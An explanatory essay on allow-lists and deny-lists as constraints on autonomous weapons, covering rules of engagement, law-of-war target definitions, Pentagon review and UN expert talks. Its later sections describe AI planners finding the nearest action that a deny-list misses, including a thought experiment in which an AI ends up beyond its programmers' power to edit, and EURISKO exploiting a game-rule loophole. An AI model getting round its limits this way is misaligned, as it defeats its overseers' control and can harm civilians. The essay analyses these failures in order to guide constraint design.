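# Allow-lists and deny-lists for autonomous military action

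## What allow-lists and deny-lists are

An allow-list is a list of the options a machine may use, and a deny-list is a list of the options it may not use. An unlisted option is forbidden by default under an allow-list and permitted by default under a deny-list. Programmers have long used both to limit software, and both can also limit a military machine that chooses some of its own actions.

The best-known machines of this kind are autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense defines them as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator can still override. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the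 law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* also explains how these weapons work. A human activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radio emissions, and it applies force when the readings match a stored target profile. Mines work this way, as do some loitering munitions (which circle over an area until they find a target) and the close-in guns that defend against incoming missiles. None of these needs artificial intelligence. A machine that only navigates by itself falls outside the ICRC's definition, though a list can also restrict its movements.

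A mine has one trigger and one response. More capable machines use a planner, software that searches the action space, which is all the actions the machine could physically and technically take. The planner generates candidate actions or sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes against its objective and returns the candidate with the highest score. A list filters this search. The planner discards the candidates that the list rules out, either before scoring or just before execution, and takes the highest-scoring candidate left.

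Armed forces have not settled how far to hand such choices to software. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official said in the same report that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

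### A patrol aircraft

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is on a surveillance patrol along a stretch of coast. It photographs what it finds and sends the pictures to an operator. It also carries a jammer, a small missile and a guided bomb for use against radars, missile launchers, air-defence guns, warships and landing craft. Hills or enemy jamming may cut its radio link for many minutes, during which the operator can neither approve nor stop an action.

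The aircraft is invented, but the combination is plausible. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes US Army guidance of October 2026 that calls for faster fielding of autonomous fires and of autonomous reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition by fiscal year 2028. Most autonomous weapons now in use operate in less demanding conditions. The ICRC observes that many are fixed in place and that almost all have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene.

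Lists can govern which targets this aircraft may attack, which weapons it may use and how it may move. A strike combines all three. If the aircraft can approach any target in six ways, its three weapons and five target types make 90 possible strikes. Ten unarmed actions, such as circling, photographing, reporting and flying home, bring the action space to 100. A real aircraft's action space would be much larger, because headings, speeds and release times vary continuously, but this small example is enough to show how the lists work.

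### The formal definitions

A deny-list D is a subset of the action space A, and it permits A − D, every action in A that is not in D. An allow-list W is also a subset of A, and it permits only the actions in W. In either case, the planner picks the highest-scoring permitted action.

Suppose that two of the aircraft's six approaches cross a town. The commander forbids the guided bomb on both, because a bomb that fell short would land among houses. She allows the jammer and the small missile there, since the missile's warhead is much lighter. Her deny-list therefore contains 10 actions, which cover one weapon against five target types on two approaches. The other 90 actions are allowed. If she had listed those 90 as an allow-list instead, the aircraft would have behaved the same way.

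This holds in general, so long as A is fixed and fully described. Any deny-list D permits the same actions as the allow-list W = A − D. Likewise, any allow-list W permits the same actions as the deny-list D = A − W, because removing everything outside W from A leaves W. The planner receives the same permitted set from either list and makes the same choice. Under these conditions there is no safety reason to prefer one form, but there may be a clerical one, since 10 entries are easier to write and check than 90.

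### Where the two lists part

Now a ground crew fits a fourth weapon, a heavy missile with a warhead as large as the bomb's, and nobody edits either list. The missile can engage the same five target types on the same six approaches, which adds 30 actions.

| | Before the new missile | After the new missile |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the action space | 100 | 130 |
| Permitted by the deny-list | 90 | 120 |
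| Permitted by the allow-list | 90 | 90 |
| Actions that endanger the town but that the deny-list permits | 0 | 10 |
| Acceptable actions that the allow-list forbids | 0 | 20 |

If N stands for the new actions, the deny-list now permits (A − D) and all of N, while the allow-list still permits only W. The two permitted sets differ by exactly N. In the example, ten of the new actions send the heavy missile over the town. The commander's reason for ruling out the bomb applies to them too, but her deny-list covers only the bomb, so it permits them. The other 20 are as acceptable as anything on the original allow-list, but the allow-list blocks them.

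Coverage is the share of relevant cases that a list's entries describe correctly. Twenty actions now endanger the town and the deny-list describes 10 of them, so its coverage is 50 per cent. The allow-list describes 90 of the 110 acceptable actions, or about 82 per cent. These percentages do not show which list is better, because a gap in the deny-list can put a warhead in a town, while a gap in the allow-list can leave the aircraft without the right response to a threat. The planner also chooses the permitted action that scores highest, so a single dangerous action missing from the deny-list can be enough to cause harm. Such an action often scores highest when it closely resembles a forbidden one (the "nearest unblocked strategy").

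Someone should review the 30 new actions whichever list is in use. Until then, the default rule determines whether they are allowed, so it matters how reliably a change to the machine leads to a change to the list. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a new senior review, before development and again before fielding, if a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon differs so substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. This requirement would probably apply to the heavy missile if it changed what the aircraft was for, but might not apply to a small software update that let the aircraft fly lower.

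The directive's wording may have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary to ask what would mitigate the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding or shortens testing. Less testing would also affect allow-lists and deny-lists, because testing is one of the main ways to find out what a modified machine can do. Without enough of it, drafters will work from a poorer description of the action space.

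Even if the hardware never changes, the two lists can permit different actions when the drafters describe only part of A. Call that part B. The drafters write D by picking out the bad actions in B, and they write W as B − D. The allow-list permits only B − D, while the deny-list also permits everything in A outside B. For example, the drafters may not have considered that the aircraft could fly itself into a radar mast, though it could do so from its first day in service. Only the deny-list would permit that action.

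Machine learning makes it harder to describe fully what a weapon will do. The ICRC is concerned about weapons whose functioning can change after activation through machine learning, and about swarms that show emergent behaviour, where any prediction would have to rest on probabilities. It recommends that a treaty prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. An allow-list can restrict a learning system to known types of action, but it would not remove that objection, because the commander could not tell from the list which of those actions the system will take or what will follow.

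An allow-list or deny-list of single actions does not block harmful sequences of permitted ones. One low pass over a fishing boat may be harmless where three in a row amount to a threat, and an allow-list that approves each pass separately approves all three. The original 100 actions yield a million ordered sequences of three, if repeats count, and 729,000 of those use only permitted actions, which is more than any drafter will read through. To apply default refusal to sequences, the drafters would have to list permitted sequences or add a limit on repetition.

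### What an entry can contain

So far each entry has been a single action. In practice drafters write descriptions that cover many actions, and the choice of description matters as much as the choice of list. The commander could forbid her 10 actions with the single line "no guided bomb on the two town approaches". Had she written "no large warhead on the two town approaches", the line would have covered the heavy missile as soon as the crew fitted it, and the deny-list would have permitted 110 actions instead of 120. Similarly, if the allow-list had included "any weapon on board, on the four approaches clear of the town", it would have covered the 20 acceptable new actions and also permitted 110. The two lists would then have agreed again, because each used a description that matched the commander's reason. However, the broad allow-list entry would also permit any weapon added later on those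 four approaches.

An allow-list with broad enough permissions is in effect a deny-list. "The aircraft may do anything except release the guided bomb over the town" is worded as a permission, but it permits any action that its author never thought of. Whether a rule is an allow-list or a deny-list depends on whether it forbids or permits actions that nobody foresaw.

An entry may describe an action, an object or an effect. "Release the bomb on the northern approach" describes an action, and software can check it against the command it is about to execute. "The hospital at these coordinates" describes an object. It covers every weapon and every approach, but it relies on correct coordinates or on sensors that recognise the building. "No blast that reaches the hospital" describes an effect. It comes closest of the three to what the commander cares about, and it also rules out a strike on a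 fuel store next door if the blast would reach the hospital. It is the hardest to apply, because the machine has to predict the blast before it acts and can misapply the rule if the prediction is wrong.

Entries can also set conditions on place, time and target. An allow-list for the patrol aircraft might permit the small missile against radars, within a marked area of sea and shore, between midnight and 4 a.m. The ICRC proposes similar legal limits for the autonomous weapons it would not prohibit outright. These would restrict the types of target, the duration, scale and geographic scope of operation, and the situations of use, so that the weapons operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The Department of Defense directive requires systems to complete an engagement within a timeframe, an area and other constraints consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators.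 A system that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. An aircraft out of radio contact may be unable to obtain that input, so a list also needs a fallback action for when no permitted action fits.

Once entries have conditions, what the machine may do changes from moment to moment. Adding a condition to an allow-list entry permits less, while adding one to a deny-list entry permits more because the prohibition applies in fewer cases. The two lists also behave differently when a condition cannot be checked. Suppose entries apply only when the software can confirm their conditions, and jamming prevents the aircraft from determining its position. The allow-list entry "radars may be attacked inside the box" stops applying, so the aircraft holds fire. The deny-list entry "no attacks inside the town boundary" also stops applying, so the aircraft may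 fire. A designer can reverse the second result by treating an unknown position as inside the boundary, but must remember to handle every conditional prohibition on the list this way.

In their 1975 computer security tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define an access control list as a list of those with authority to use some object, which makes it an allow-list. Their principle of "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. They argue that the designers of a large system will consider some objects inadequately, and that refusing access to those is safer. They add that a faulty permission tends to refuse access, which people soon notice, while a faulty exclusion tends to grant access, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

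The first reason applies to the patrol aircraft with little change. The second depends on a user complaining when they cannot open a file, and on the file coming to no harm in the meantime. These conditions may not hold for an aircraft. If it wrongly refuses an action while out of contact, it may have no way to report the refusal until the link returns, and by then the refusal may have led to the loss of the aircraft or of the people it was supposed to warn.

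## Which default military orders and the law of war use

Military orders use both defaults, forbidding some actions unless they are authorized and allowing others unless they are prohibited. In the US system, certain options require approval from senior authorities, while officers closer to the fighting may use the rest unless someone restricts them. The law of war also uses both defaults. It permits attacks only on targets that meet a legal definition, but it permits any weapon that no rule forbids.

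### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and how a military may use force. US forces work from a standing set dated 2005, parts of which are secret. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a 2020 handbook for US military lawyers, explains how commanders adapt the standing rules to a mission by adding "supplemental measures".

A measure's default depends on who may approve it. Measures reserved for the President, the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander (the senior officer responsible for a region or function) are generally permissive, meaning that the operation, tactic or weapon is off limits until that authority approves it. Measures delegated to subordinate commanders are all restrictive. If no restrictive measure is in force, a commander may generally use any available weapon or tactic, with reasonable force, without asking first.

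Let A be the available actions, R the reserved actions, G the reserved actions that a senior authority has granted, and D the actions that a subordinate commander has restricted. The permitted set is A − R, plus G, minus D. Suppose the patrol aircraft starts with 100 actions, and headquarters reserves the 30 that use its jammer. Headquarters then grants jamming against radars, which restores 6. The commander still forbids the guided bomb on the two town approaches, which removes 10 and leaves 66 permitted actions. When the ground crew fits the heavy missile, the total rises to 96, including the 10 that send a large warhead over the town. The system works as an allow-list for reserved actions, which need a grant, but it permits a new weapon that matches no reserved description.

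The reserved measures probably reflect political risk as much as physical danger. The chapter notes that rules of engagement may restrict certain targets or weapons to influence world opinion or limit escalation, and that these rules matter most where forces may be unable to reach higher authority. It also describes a check on excessive caution, which requires subordinate commanders to notify the Secretary of Defense through the chain of command if they further restrict rules the Secretary has approved.

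Supplemental measures never limit a US unit commander's right and obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, although commanders may limit individual self-defence by their members. Unit self-defence also covers other US forces nearby. Whether an attack is imminent depends on all the facts and circumstances known at the time, and according to the chapter, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. If a designer copied this exception into the patrol aircraft's software, the software could override every list based on its own estimate of someone's intentions.

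A permission can also cover a group. Once the appropriate US authority declares a force hostile, US units may engage its members for belonging to it, even if they are doing nothing threatening. Members who surrender or are too wounded or sick to fight remain protected. The declaration is therefore an allow-list entry with prohibited exceptions, which are much harder for a sensor to recognise than a uniform or a vehicle.

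The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), written for any nation or coalition to use, takes the opposite default for unlisted actions. Commanders must assume that they have no authority to take an action that the rules do not address, except in individual and unit self-defence. However, ships and aircraft need no specific rule to exercise freedom of navigation and overflight, so drafters list only restrictions on those freedoms, though they may add permissions for clarity.

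The handbook also contains prohibitions. Even where anything not permitted is already forbidden, a prohibition can make an exception to a broad permission or settle an argument about what is allowed. Permissions are often broad. Authority to use deadly force, for example, includes authority to use every lesser degree of force that the law permits. Without this rule, a soldier could have permission to shoot someone but not to push him away. Similarly, if the patrol aircraft's allow-list included the missile for use against radars but omitted the jammer, the planner could destroy a radar but not jam it.

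Cole and colleagues also leave blanks in many rules for ranges, weapon types, nationalities or kinds of conduct, and they keep spare numbers for rules that may be added later. A "retained" rule has no effect until a named commander approves its use, case by case or for a set period, area or mission. Subordinates may narrow the rules they receive but not exceed them. A commander who finds the rules unclear or insufficient must immediately ask for clarification.

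A US commander who thinks of an unlisted tactic may therefore generally use it, while a commander under the Sanremo approach must ask permission first. The coalition setting probably explains much of the difference, because partners may have different treaties, national laws and policies, and each could fill a gap in the rules differently. The Sanremo default is tolerable partly because a person can send a message and get an answer. An autonomous aircraft behind a hill with no radio link can't ask, so unlisted tactics remain forbidden to it.

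### Air-defence orders

Air-defence crews switch between defaults when ordered to. US and NATO forces use three orders, called weapons control statuses, to tell crews which aircraft they may fire at.

| Order | Identified as hostile | Not identified | Identified as friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | May fire | May fire | May not fire |
| Weapons tight | May fire | May not fire | May not fire |
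| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | May not fire |

"Weapons free" is a deny-list whose only entry is friendly aircraft, while "weapons tight" is an allow-list whose only entry is hostile aircraft. The two orders differ only in how they treat unidentified aircraft. If a radar shows 20 friendly aircraft, 5 hostile ones and 15 unidentified ones, the crew may fire at the 5 hostile and 15 unidentified aircraft under "weapons free", but only at the 5 hostile ones under "weapons tight".

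The safer order depends on what the 15 are. If 12 are airliners and returning friendly aircraft, "weapons free" exposes all 12 to attack. If 12 are enemy bombers, "weapons tight" lets them come closer until someone identifies them or they attack. A commander can choose according to how many friendly and civilian aircraft she expects, and can set different orders for different areas or types of target. The law of war still applies under "weapons free", so airliners remain legally protected, but the order leaves fewer safeguards against shooting one down.

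Both orders depend on correct identification. "Weapons tight" does not protect an aircraft that the system has wrongly labelled hostile, as happened when US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003.

### Fire-support measures

Artillery, aircraft and ships firing in support of troops can easily hit their own side. US joint doctrine manages this risk with lines and areas drawn on a map. Some of these, called permissive measures, remove the need to consult before firing. Any weapon may fire into a free-fire area without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up. Beyond a coordinated fire line, surface-to-surface weapons may fire at any time without further coordination, within the boundaries of the headquarters that set the line.

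Restrictive measures add requirements that units must meet before they fire. A restrictive fire line separates friendly forces that are moving towards each other. Neither may fire across it, or let the effects of its fire cross it, without coordinating with the other. A restrictive fire area sets specific limits, such as a ban on certain munitions, and units must coordinate before exceeding them. A no-fire area bars all fire and its effects, unless the headquarters that set it up approves an individual mission or a friendly force inside it is defending itself against an enemy attack.

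These measures mostly determine whether a unit has to consult anyone before firing. Designating a free-fire area does not make anything inside it a lawful target, and the rules of engagement and the law of war still apply there. Software that treated the area as an allow-list entry for targets would turn permission to fire without consulting into permission to attack anything it found there. The restrictive measures would also work differently for a machine. A gun crew can radio the unit on the other side of a line and fire a few minutes later, but the patrol aircraft without its link cannot coordinate, so a requirement to do so would prohibit it from firing.

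### What the law allows as a target

Lawyers have tried both a closed list of lawful targets and a general definition. The closed list appears in the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which a commission of jurists drafted in 1922–23 and which never became a treaty. Article 24 began with a test, under which a military objective was an object whose destruction or injury would give the attacker a distinct military advantage. It then limited bombardment to five classes:

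- military forces
- military works
- military establishments or depots
- factories that were important and well-known centres for making arms, ammunition or distinctively military supplies
- lines of communication or transport used for military purposes

An object had to satisfy the test and belong to one of the classes. Some of the classes were broad enough to cover later inventions. A military radar would probably have counted as a military work. A power station that supplied both a tank factory and a city was much harder to fit into any class, even if destroying it would have brought a great advantage.

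The ICRC tried a longer list in its 1956 draft rules for limiting the dangers to civilians in war. Article 7 allowed attacks only on categories of objective generally acknowledged to be of military importance, and an annex listed them. They included armed forces and their positions, munitions stores, airfields, railways and bridges of fundamental military importance, broadcasting stations, arms factories, plants providing energy mainly for national defence, and weapons research centres. Even an object in a listed category could not be attacked if destroying it offered no military advantage at the time. The ICRC expected the list to become outdated, so it proposed that a group of experts review it at least every ten years.

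Governments did not take up the draft, probably more because the nuclear powers opposed another of its articles than because of its list. That article would have prohibited weapons whose effects could spread beyond the user's control, including by radioactivity. But when the ICRC and governments returned to the subject in the 1970s, they chose a definition instead of a list. A list would have been hard to agree on and was bound to leave something out, and weapons and industries would have changed faster than states could amend a treaty. It is also hard to list an object whose role changes. For example, a school is a civilian object until soldiers fire from its windows, and it becomes one again after they leave.

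Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank meets the first condition by its nature, a mountain pass by its location, a half-built barracks by its purpose (intended future use) and a school housing troops by its use. Any object that fails either condition is civilian, and attackers may not target it. When in doubt about whether a building normally used by civilians, such as a house or school, has a military use, an attacker must presume that it has none.

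The article therefore has the default of an allow-list, since it forbids attacks on anything that does not qualify. The 1923 Hague list named kinds of object, while Article 52(2) describes an object's contribution and the advantage of attacking it, so it can cover things that did not exist in 1977. This wording also leaves room for disagreement about borderline cases. The United States, which never ratified the protocol, uses a similar definition but counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil facilities that fund it. Many other states and lawyers reject that reading.

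A machine cannot apply this definition as a commander can, because the patrol aircraft's sensor readings do not show what advantage destroying an object would bring that afternoon. For this reason the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. These are much less likely than other objectives to have become protected civilian objects by the time the weapon strikes. The paper's example of an objective that changes in this way is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to wholly civilian use before the attack.

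The proposal would bring back something close to the old lists, but only for machines. It would narrow what they may attack without making every tank a lawful target, since a commander would still have to apply Article 52(2) and protect a crew that had surrendered. The drawback is that an autonomous weapon could not attack a lorry carrying ammunition if the lorry was a military objective only because of how it was being used.

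For weapons themselves, by contrast, the law uses a deny-list. A new weapon is lawful unless a treaty prohibits it or it breaks a general rule, such as the bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate. Lawyers have long worried about the gap this leaves. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons before using them, and under many treaties, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases the treaty does not cover. These rules make it harder to argue that a weapon is acceptable merely because nobody has banned it, although a general principle is harder to enforce than a specific prohibition.

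### Exemptions from Pentagon review

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive applies an allow-list to procurement, because an autonomous weapon needs senior review unless it fits an exemption. The exempt categories are:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected and which have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on crewed bases, ships or vehicles, and that select only materiel (objects, as opposed to people)
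- operator-supervised weapons that select only materiel and defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, to materiel

Any other autonomous weapon must go through review by default, so a new kind of weapon gets more scrutiny because no entry describes it. The patrol aircraft would probably fit the last category if it carried only its jammer and used it only on radars. It would not fit if it carried a missile that it could fire at landing craft while out of contact, because that force is lethal and no operator would be supervising. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the separate legal review is still required. An exemption does not authorise any particular attack, so the weapon remains subject to the rules of engagement.

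The update that the White House ordered in 2026 may have changed this list of exemptions. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, August 2026) still attributes the 2023 text's definition of an autonomous weapon to the directive, but a revision could keep that definition and change the exemptions. Adding one category to the list would exempt every weapon that fits it from senior review.

### The UN expert group's text

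States have been discussing rules specific to these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. From 2024 to 2026, its group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible instrument. In its provisional *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, the group tried to combine the two defaults.

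Its prohibitions were a short deny-list. Among other things, they barred the use of systems that cannot comply with the law of war and systems whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. Other provisions worked more like an allow-list, because they asked states to set bounds in advance. Under them, states would limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a system can undertake autonomously, and would confine the system to a defined perimeter and to military objects. States would also ensure that the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.

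The cap on engagements would limit repetition, which a list of single actions does not do. The rule on mission parameters is looser. If the patrol aircraft learned each night to accept slightly fainter radar signals as matches, each change might not be significant on its own, but after a month the aircraft could be attacking things its commander never approved. A stricter rule would require comparing the parameters with those she originally authorised.

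The text changed considerably before the group adopted it. In its August working paper, the ICRC objected that the July draft no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature and didn't ban autonomous weapons that target people. It still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another draft dated 3 September, one day before the session ended.

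Much of the final session concerned which systems the text would cover. Under the proposed wording, a system that attacks only a "specific group of targets" chosen by people would not count as an autonomous weapon. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets" because its delegate feared that the other wording could let people name a category and leave the machine to pick individuals within it. Ireland argued that even a human's choice of target becomes less reliable the longer and farther the system operates, and that the exclusion could leave problematic systems outside the text.

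Hours before adoption, the chair recorded an understanding that partly addressed this concern. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. The exclusion does not apply if the system decides which objects within a class to attack. An allow-list of "the three radars on this headland" could therefore take the patrol aircraft outside the description, while a list of "radars" would not. The understanding did not resolve Ireland's objection, since one of the three radars could move, or civilians could arrive beside it, while the aircraft was on its way.

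The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The convention has 128 states parties, according to the Italian Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report describes the weapons it covers, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch also says that some states, including Russia and the United States, weakened the text. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December limits on targets,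 area and duration are therefore evidence of what the group had provisionally accepted, but may not match the adopted wording.

The text still contained a provision on mission parameters on the last day. According to the transcript of the chair's remarks, Türkiye said that, in its understanding, paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human has already authorised. On that reading, the parameters form an allow-list within which the machine may choose freely. A parameter as broad as "protect yourself" would leave the machine many possible actions.

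The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument. Anews reported that the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, but that the conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". A majority of states favoured binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. The conference president expected the work to clarify which weapons the law of war can prohibit and which it can only regulate. Until states agree on such rules, the convention's default allows a state to field an autonomous weapon that no existing rule forbids.

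## Why a list of forbidden actions leaves equivalents open

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, expects that each time a deny-list forbids an action, a planner will switch to the most similar action still permitted, called the nearest unblocked strategy. The entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* on Arbital, a reference site about AI, explains the idea with a story.

In one thought experiment, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with chores, but as it grows more capable it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points from any plan in which the AI administers heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug they can find on the official schedules, and it plans to research a new one. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine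 to do so, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise heroin. After one more penalty the AI returns to chores and seems to behave well, until it works out how to make brains release large amounts of their own opiates. By then nobody can edit the AI against its will.

In each round, the AI's best option is X, and the programmers add a penalty P that covers X. The AI then chooses something acceptable until its options expand, when the new best option is X with the smallest change that escapes P. Before that happens, the patch can look complete because it has only been tested against the old options. A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty but not a deny-list entry. Neither has any effect on an option that its description doesn't cover.

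### The three conditions

Yudkowsky expects the problem when a system searches for ways to reach a goal, its surroundings offer too many similar options for anyone to describe, and it has no full account of what its makers value. The patrol aircraft can meet all three conditions, though it need not.

Suppose an autonomous planner's objective is to stop a radar on a headland from tracking ships for the next hour. A power line from a substation supplies both the radar and the town's hospital. Guns surround the radar, so the planner gives a direct strike only 70 points, but it gives a strike on the substation 90. If the commander forbids strikes on the substation, the planner will choose the next-highest option, which is to bring down a pylon just outside the substation's fence. That option scores 89, only one point less, and would still cut off the hospital's power.

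A mine could not do this because it has only one response. Many planners are also too limited to find the pylon. If the aircraft's software chooses only among the 90 strikes in the original example, which cover five types of military target, a pylon is never a candidate and the gap in the deny-list does no harm. But then the fixed menu of candidates is protecting the hospital, and that menu is an allow-list. If a software update lets the planner propose its own targets, the hospital loses this protection even though the deny-list is unchanged.

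Even a system with weak search may replace a forbidden action with an equivalent one. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of an early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its programmers forbid that, the program may move the queen to the left edge for the same reasons.

In a small closed game, a deny-list can be complete. The centre square in noughts and crosses lies on four winning lines, each corner on three and each side square on two. A programmer who wants to ban the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is equivalent. Nobody can check every equivalent on a coastline, where pylons, transformers, switches and buried cables all carry the hospital's power, and a neighbouring town's grid may carry some of it on a cold evening. The drafters could go through the 100 actions in the original example one by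 one, but the effects of each would still change with the weather and with where people were.

Chess shows that a rich domain alone does not cause the problem. It has far too many positions to list, but its rules define winning completely, so its programmers need no growing list of bad moves. The aircraft's objective includes silencing the radar and perhaps the aircraft's survival, but not the hospital. A programmer could add the hospital to the score, then the water pumps and the harbour lights, and still leave out other things the commander would mind losing. Arbital compares this to the word "poisonous", which people use easily even though the set of molecules it covers is extremely complicated.

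Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects in the comments that a system that maximises a goal and rules out some bad solutions with ad hoc penalties looks "totally doomed". He expects reasonable people to mostly explore other designs, so the problem counts against one approach more than against AI in general. Yudkowsky suspects that advanced systems will maximise something over a rich set of options anyway. Christiano's objection probably carries less weight for military planners, since planning software is commonly written to score plans against an explicit objective and discard those that break a constraint. The objection still suggests working on the objective as well as the list.

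### Equivalence by effect

Striking the pylon is equivalent to striking the substation because it has similar consequences, even though the two targets look nothing alike. Let G(a) be the score that action a earns, and let H(a) be how much it causes of the harm that the commander wrote her prohibition to prevent. An unlisted action b is equivalent to a forbidden action a if G(b) is close to or above G(a) and H(b) is close to or above H(a).

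An action can meet one half of this definition without the other. Beyond the town the line forks, and one spur serves only the headland. Striking a pylon on that spur scores lower, at 85 points, because repair crews could reach it sooner, but it leaves the hospital's power on. The commander would want this strike. But the pylon looks just like the harmful one from the air, so a ban on striking pylons would rule out both. Bombing the hospital's emergency generator, by contrast, would endanger patients without affecting the radar, so the planner has no reason to choose it.

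Now suppose 20 pylons stand between the substation and the fork, and the drafters list them one at a time from maps and photographs. Each pylon has probability p of being listed, independently of the others. If there are n harmful equivalents, the list includes all of them with probability pⁿ and leaves at least one open with probability 1 − pⁿ.

| Chance of listing each equivalent | At least one open, n = 5 | At least one open, n = 20 | At least one open, n = 200 |
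|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 18% |

If drafters have a 95 per cent chance of listing each of 20 pylons, they have a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one. If they must also list every transformer, switch and cable joint, bringing the total to 200 items, they are almost certain to leave a gap. To keep the chance of a gap down to 5 per cent, their chance of missing each item could be no more than about 1 in 390 for 20 items, and 1 in 3,900 for 200.

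A gap leads to a blackout only if the planner finds the open action and that action outscores every acceptable one. Here the open action would outscore them, since each harmful pylon earns about 89 points and the best harmless strike earns 85. If the spur pylon earned 95, the planner would choose it despite the gaps.

The formula also assumes that drafters catch or miss each item separately, which isn't true when one entry covers a whole class. "No part of the line between the substation and the fork" covers all 20 pylons at once. If the drafters have a 95 per cent chance of writing that entry, their chance of leaving a gap is 5 per cent, however many pylons there are. With separate entries, 64 per cent of lists would have a gap, usually of one or two pylons. The average number of open pylons is one in both cases, because a list without the class entry leaves all 20 open. But the planner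 needs only one open pylon, so the class entry protects the hospital much better.

Real mistakes probably fall somewhere in between. An old map may leave out a stretch of line, so the drafters miss five pylons at once, and a second drafter using the same map would miss them too. The drafters can also set the boundary of a class in the wrong place. If the entry covers everything within two kilometres of the substation, the planner can choose the first pylon beyond that.

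### EURISKO's fleets

An early computer program did something similar with the rules of a war game. In 1976, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived EURISKO, a program that would invent designs and its own rules of thumb for improving them. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how he entered its designs in the national championship of the game, Traveller. Players met in San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend of 1981 with fleets of imaginary ships they had designed on a budget of one trillion credits.

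Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that each ship had 50 parameters with about ten values each, allowing roughly 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship, and that a fleet could include up to 100 different ships. Over about 1,300 hours of computing, EURISKO altered a fleet, ran simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Roughly every 12 hours of running time, Lenat deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gives himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program 40 per cent.

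EURISKO started from a fleet of 20 large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun, and most human entrants brought something similar. It ended with 96 ships, most of a single slow, heavily armoured type that carried many small missiles. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost 5, which left 81 against 15. The opponent lost its remaining ships over the next four exchanges.

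The fleet also included one tiny ship that no ordinary enemy could hit. If a battle went badly, Lenat could leave this ship at the front while the others withdrew for repairs, then begin the battle again. He could do this as often as he liked. He explained this to his opponent in the final, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

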